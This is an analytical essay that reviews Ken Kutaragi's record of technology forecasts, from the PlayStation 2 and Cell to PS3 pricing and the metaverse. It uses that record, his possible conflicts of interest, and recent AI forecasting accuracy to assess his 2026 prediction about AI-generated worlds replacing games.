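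Kutaragi made much the same prediction again about 25 years later, in 2026. Simulated physics did become common in games, but characters mostly kept following human-written scripts.

His dates were too early as well. In October 1999 he presented plans that pointed to a PlayStation 3 in 2002, a date that The Register's *PlayStation 3 to ship 2002* (1999) described as optimistic. The console went on sale in November 2006. He also expected a later version of the PlayStation 2's main chip to have half a billion transistors and far surpass Intel's Pentium within six years. The chip in the PlayStation 3 had about 234 million, and Intel was by then selling a Pentium with 376 million.

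Kutaragi also wanted households to buy, download and play films and music through the PlayStation 2. The boldest remark attributed to him on this subject is that owners could "jack into The Matrix" from the following year. GamesRadar+'s *Our 10 favorite Ken Kutaragi quotes* reprinted it in 2007 without a source, alongside two other quotations that it said a blog had invented, so the remark is weaker evidence than the slides.

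The PlayStation 2 became the best-selling console ever, with 160 million sold, but people mostly used it to play games and watch DVDs. Downloading films to a console became common only with its successors.

Kutaragi told Poole (2001), in the interview *‘PS2 is nice, but I love cars …’*, that "communication is the ultimate entertainment". He thought broadband would eventually connect every device and make exclusive games meaningless, and said that ideally a PlayStation 2 would connect to Microsoft's Xbox. He saw where online play was going 17 years before his former company accepted it in September 2018, when Sony, after resisting for months, first let PlayStation owners play Fortnite with Xbox owners.

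### Cell and the network

Sony developed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3 with IBM and Toshiba. The plan was to put it in televisions and other home devices too, and have them share work. A program would split a large job into small pieces, each bundled with its data, and any idle Cell chip could process one. The Register's *Kutaragi to pilot PlayStation development?* (2007) cited Sony's earlier suggestion that consoles might one day work together over the internet to draw scenes or run online games without huge servers.

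Sending part of the work to another house and getting the result back can easily take longer than a game has to finish a frame. Sharing work this way did succeed for Folding@home, a scientific project that simulates how proteins fold, because it didn't need results that quickly. Kutaragi had pointed to the project in his keynote at the 2006 Tokyo Game Show, and millions of PlayStation 3 owners later let it use their consoles. But few other home devices contained a Cell chip, and Sony switched to what Gamereactor calls "regular PC hardware" for the PlayStation 4.

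Kutaragi's forecast about streaming was much more accurate. In the same keynote, reported by Carless (2006) in *Special*, he said that networks and servers were still too slow to stream all game data in real time, but that they would be fast enough "perhaps in 10 years". In 2014, two years ahead of that date, Sony launched a service that streamed whole games. Twenty years after the keynote, though, most players still run games on a machine at home.

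Kutaragi told the trade paper EE Times in 2007 that he had a vision of the PlayStation 4, 5 and 6, "which will merge into the network". The idea he repeated to 高村, that platforms will melt into the net, is therefore at least 19 years old. The PlayStation 4 and 5 do depend on the network for downloads and online play, but they still render their own graphics. Repeating a forecast doesn't make it wrong, but it does make it weaker evidence that the change is near.

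### The price of the PlayStation 3

Kutaragi's worst misjudgement was over the price of the PlayStation 3. He wanted people to think "I will work more hours to buy one", according to Engadget's *Sony wants you to earn that PlayStation 3!* (2005). The American prices were $499 and $599. Kikizo's *PS3 Not Expensive, Says Kutaragi* (May 2006) reported that nearly 90 per cent of respondents to a poll by the Japanese magazine Famitsu called the console too expensive.

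In a reply translated by Engadget (2006), Kutaragi said that the first two PlayStations had each cost 10,000 yen more than their competitors and had still sold out. But the gap was much larger for the PlayStation 3. Nintendo's Wii cost 25,000 yen in Japan, and the cheapest PlayStation 3 cost about twice that, even after Kutaragi announced a price cut before the launch.

Sony's games division lost 232 billion yen in the financial year it launched the PlayStation 3. In one week of September 2007, the seven-year-old PlayStation 2 outsold the PlayStation 3 in Japan by 13,360 units to 13,248, according to ABC News' *Sony to Expand PS2 Business, But No PS3 Price Cut*. The PlayStation 3 recovered after further price cuts and eventually sold more than 87 million units, a little over half as many as its predecessor.

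This failure bears on the 2026 prediction in two ways. Kutaragi was selling the console at the time, so his confidence was partly salesmanship. He also argued from his earlier successes, as he does when he compares AI with the arrival of 3D graphics, and underestimated how much circumstances had changed.

### His objection to the metaverse

In January 2022, technology companies were promoting the metaverse, a shared virtual world where people would meet, work and shop, often through headsets. Kutaragi dismissed the idea in an interview, *The inventor of Sony’s PlayStation has no time for the metaverse* (Mochizuki and Furukawa, 2022). He couldn't see the point of making something "quasi-real in the virtual world", and he objected that headsets isolate people from the real world. He also asked whether people would rather be "a polished avatar" than themselves.

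His scepticism about headsets has held up well. Meta's division for virtual and augmented reality had lost more than $70 billion by the end of 2025, and most households still don't own a headset. His objection to avatars looks weaker, because millions of people meet as avatars in Roblox and Fortnite. He proposed instead to project the virtual world into the real one, like the holograms in *Star Wars*, without any device to wear. He said that at 71 he didn't plan to spend ten or twenty years on it, but nearly five years later ordinary homes have nothing like it.

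Kutaragi's remarks about headsets are compatible with his 2026 prediction, since people can watch a generated world on a television, or perhaps one day as the living-room hologram he wants. Several friends could also enter the same world together, which would fit his old belief in communication.

Kutaragi's other remarks are harder to reconcile with the forecast. A generated fantasy is quasi-real too, and a woman who spends her evenings as a knight has chosen something like a polished avatar. Kutaragi may have changed his mind. ChatGPT came out ten months after the 2022 interview, and in November 2024 he told Cena that language had become "computable" and asked him to imagine the same of time and space, so that people could move instantly to any place. Changing his mind would be a sensible response to new evidence, but he has not said whether he still worries about isolation.

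### Direction, timing and sales

| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D games at home | Right | No public date | Huge success |
| PlayStation 2 as the home's media hub | Largely right | Too early | Console succeeded, hub didn't |
| Cell chips sharing work | Mostly wrong for games | Never happened as planned | Sony abandoned the chip |
| Streaming all game data | Right | About right | Still a minority of play |
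| PlayStation 3 worth its price | Not applicable | Not applicable | Wrong at launch |
| Against headsets (2022) | Right so far | No date | Right so far |

Kutaragi has usually been right about where technology was heading, less reliable about dates, and least reliable about what customers would do with a technology once they had it. This record supports the technical part of his 2026 prediction better than his claims about replacing video games and a hundredfold market. But six forecasts are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and reporters were more likely to preserve his striking remarks than his cautious ones.

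### What he stands to gain

GamesRadar+ objects that Kutaragi has a vested interest in making AI seem inevitable. How strong that interest is depends on what his companies sell.

Ascent Robotics, where Kutaragi has worked since August 2020, develops software, sensors and machines for shops, factories and warehouses. Video Games Chronicle's *PlayStation creator Kutaragi ‘can’t see the point’ of the metaverse* describes the aim as affordable robots that can work safely beside people. Ascent would not earn money directly from people daydreaming with AI, but it could gain indirectly, because enthusiasm for AI makes it easier to raise money and because developers can use world models to train robots. Its long-term plans are closer to entertainment. Mochizuki and Furukawa reported that Kutaragi wanted to use the robots' sensor data to reproduce distant places as holograms.

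If Cyber AI Entertainment does advise other companies on AI, it has the more direct interest, because a game publisher that believed Kutaragi's prediction might well want a consultant. But he was already running the company when he gave the Ritsumeikan lecture, years before the generative AI boom, so he did not set it up to profit from that boom. Neither company appears to sell a service that generates worlds for players.

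Some of his interests also gave him reason not to make this forecast. Sony was one of two investors that put a total of 1 billion yen into Ascent in 2022, and it earns much of its money from the consoles he now thinks could disappear. If he had only wanted to please his backers, he would not have said so.

A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, because it makes him likely to make the claim whether or not it is true. Suppose someone thinks a forecast has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If an impartial expert would endorse it 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 30 per cent when it was false, the endorsement raises the chance to 75 per cent. If an expert with a stake in it would endorse it 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 80 per cent when it was false, the chance rises only to 53 per cent. The second endorsement is almost worthless as evidence, but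 it doesn't make the forecast less likely. A critic who wants to show that the forecast is less likely needs evidence about the forecast itself, such as the speed of world models or the cost of running them.

Kutaragi's 2022 remarks about headsets drew the same objection. Trusted Reviews' *Father of PlayStation Ken Kutaragi dismisses ‘annoying’ PSVR 2* called them unsurprising because he headed Ascent, which was working on a rival idea. Despite that interest, he has been right about headsets so far.

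### What recent AI forecasts suggest

Discounting every optimistic forecast from an AI executive would have led to poor predictions lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and concluded that most forecasters had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

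The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for Kutaragi's two-year forecast, live AI-generated video would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032.

A second check gives a narrower range. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, was a detailed scenario of extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who were grading a scenario they had helped write, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75 per cent. At those speeds, two years' progress would take about 2.7 to 3.1 years, which puts Kutaragi's date in the second half of 2029.

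Both calculations are only rough guides. The executives in Todd's review run the companies that train the leading models and can see results before anyone else. Kutaragi runs a robotics startup and is closer to a well-informed outsider. Still, Todd's review shows that a predicted date for AI may not be too early even if it sounds that way.

It shows much less about whether people will give up authored games. Todd scored test results, revenue and the share of work done with AI, all of which can be checked against numbers. AI companies can raise a test score by spending more on computing and research, but they can't make a group of friends prefer a generated world to Fortnite in the same way. Revenue is a closer measure of what people want, though much of it comes from businesses that buy AI for work. Eighteen months is also a short time for habits to change. Most forecasters had expected little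 change in employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

Kutaragi's own record is a better test of the claim that people will stop using the word "game". A chart in his 1999 slides showed the toy market giving way to a larger game market, and then to a still larger market for "computer entertainment" in the following decades. Game Developer (2006) reported that he laughed at the idea of calling the PlayStation 3 a game console and said it was "clearly a computer". The market grew enormously, much as the chart suggested. But Sony dropped "Computer Entertainment" from the name of its games company in 2016, and its customers still say they are playing games.
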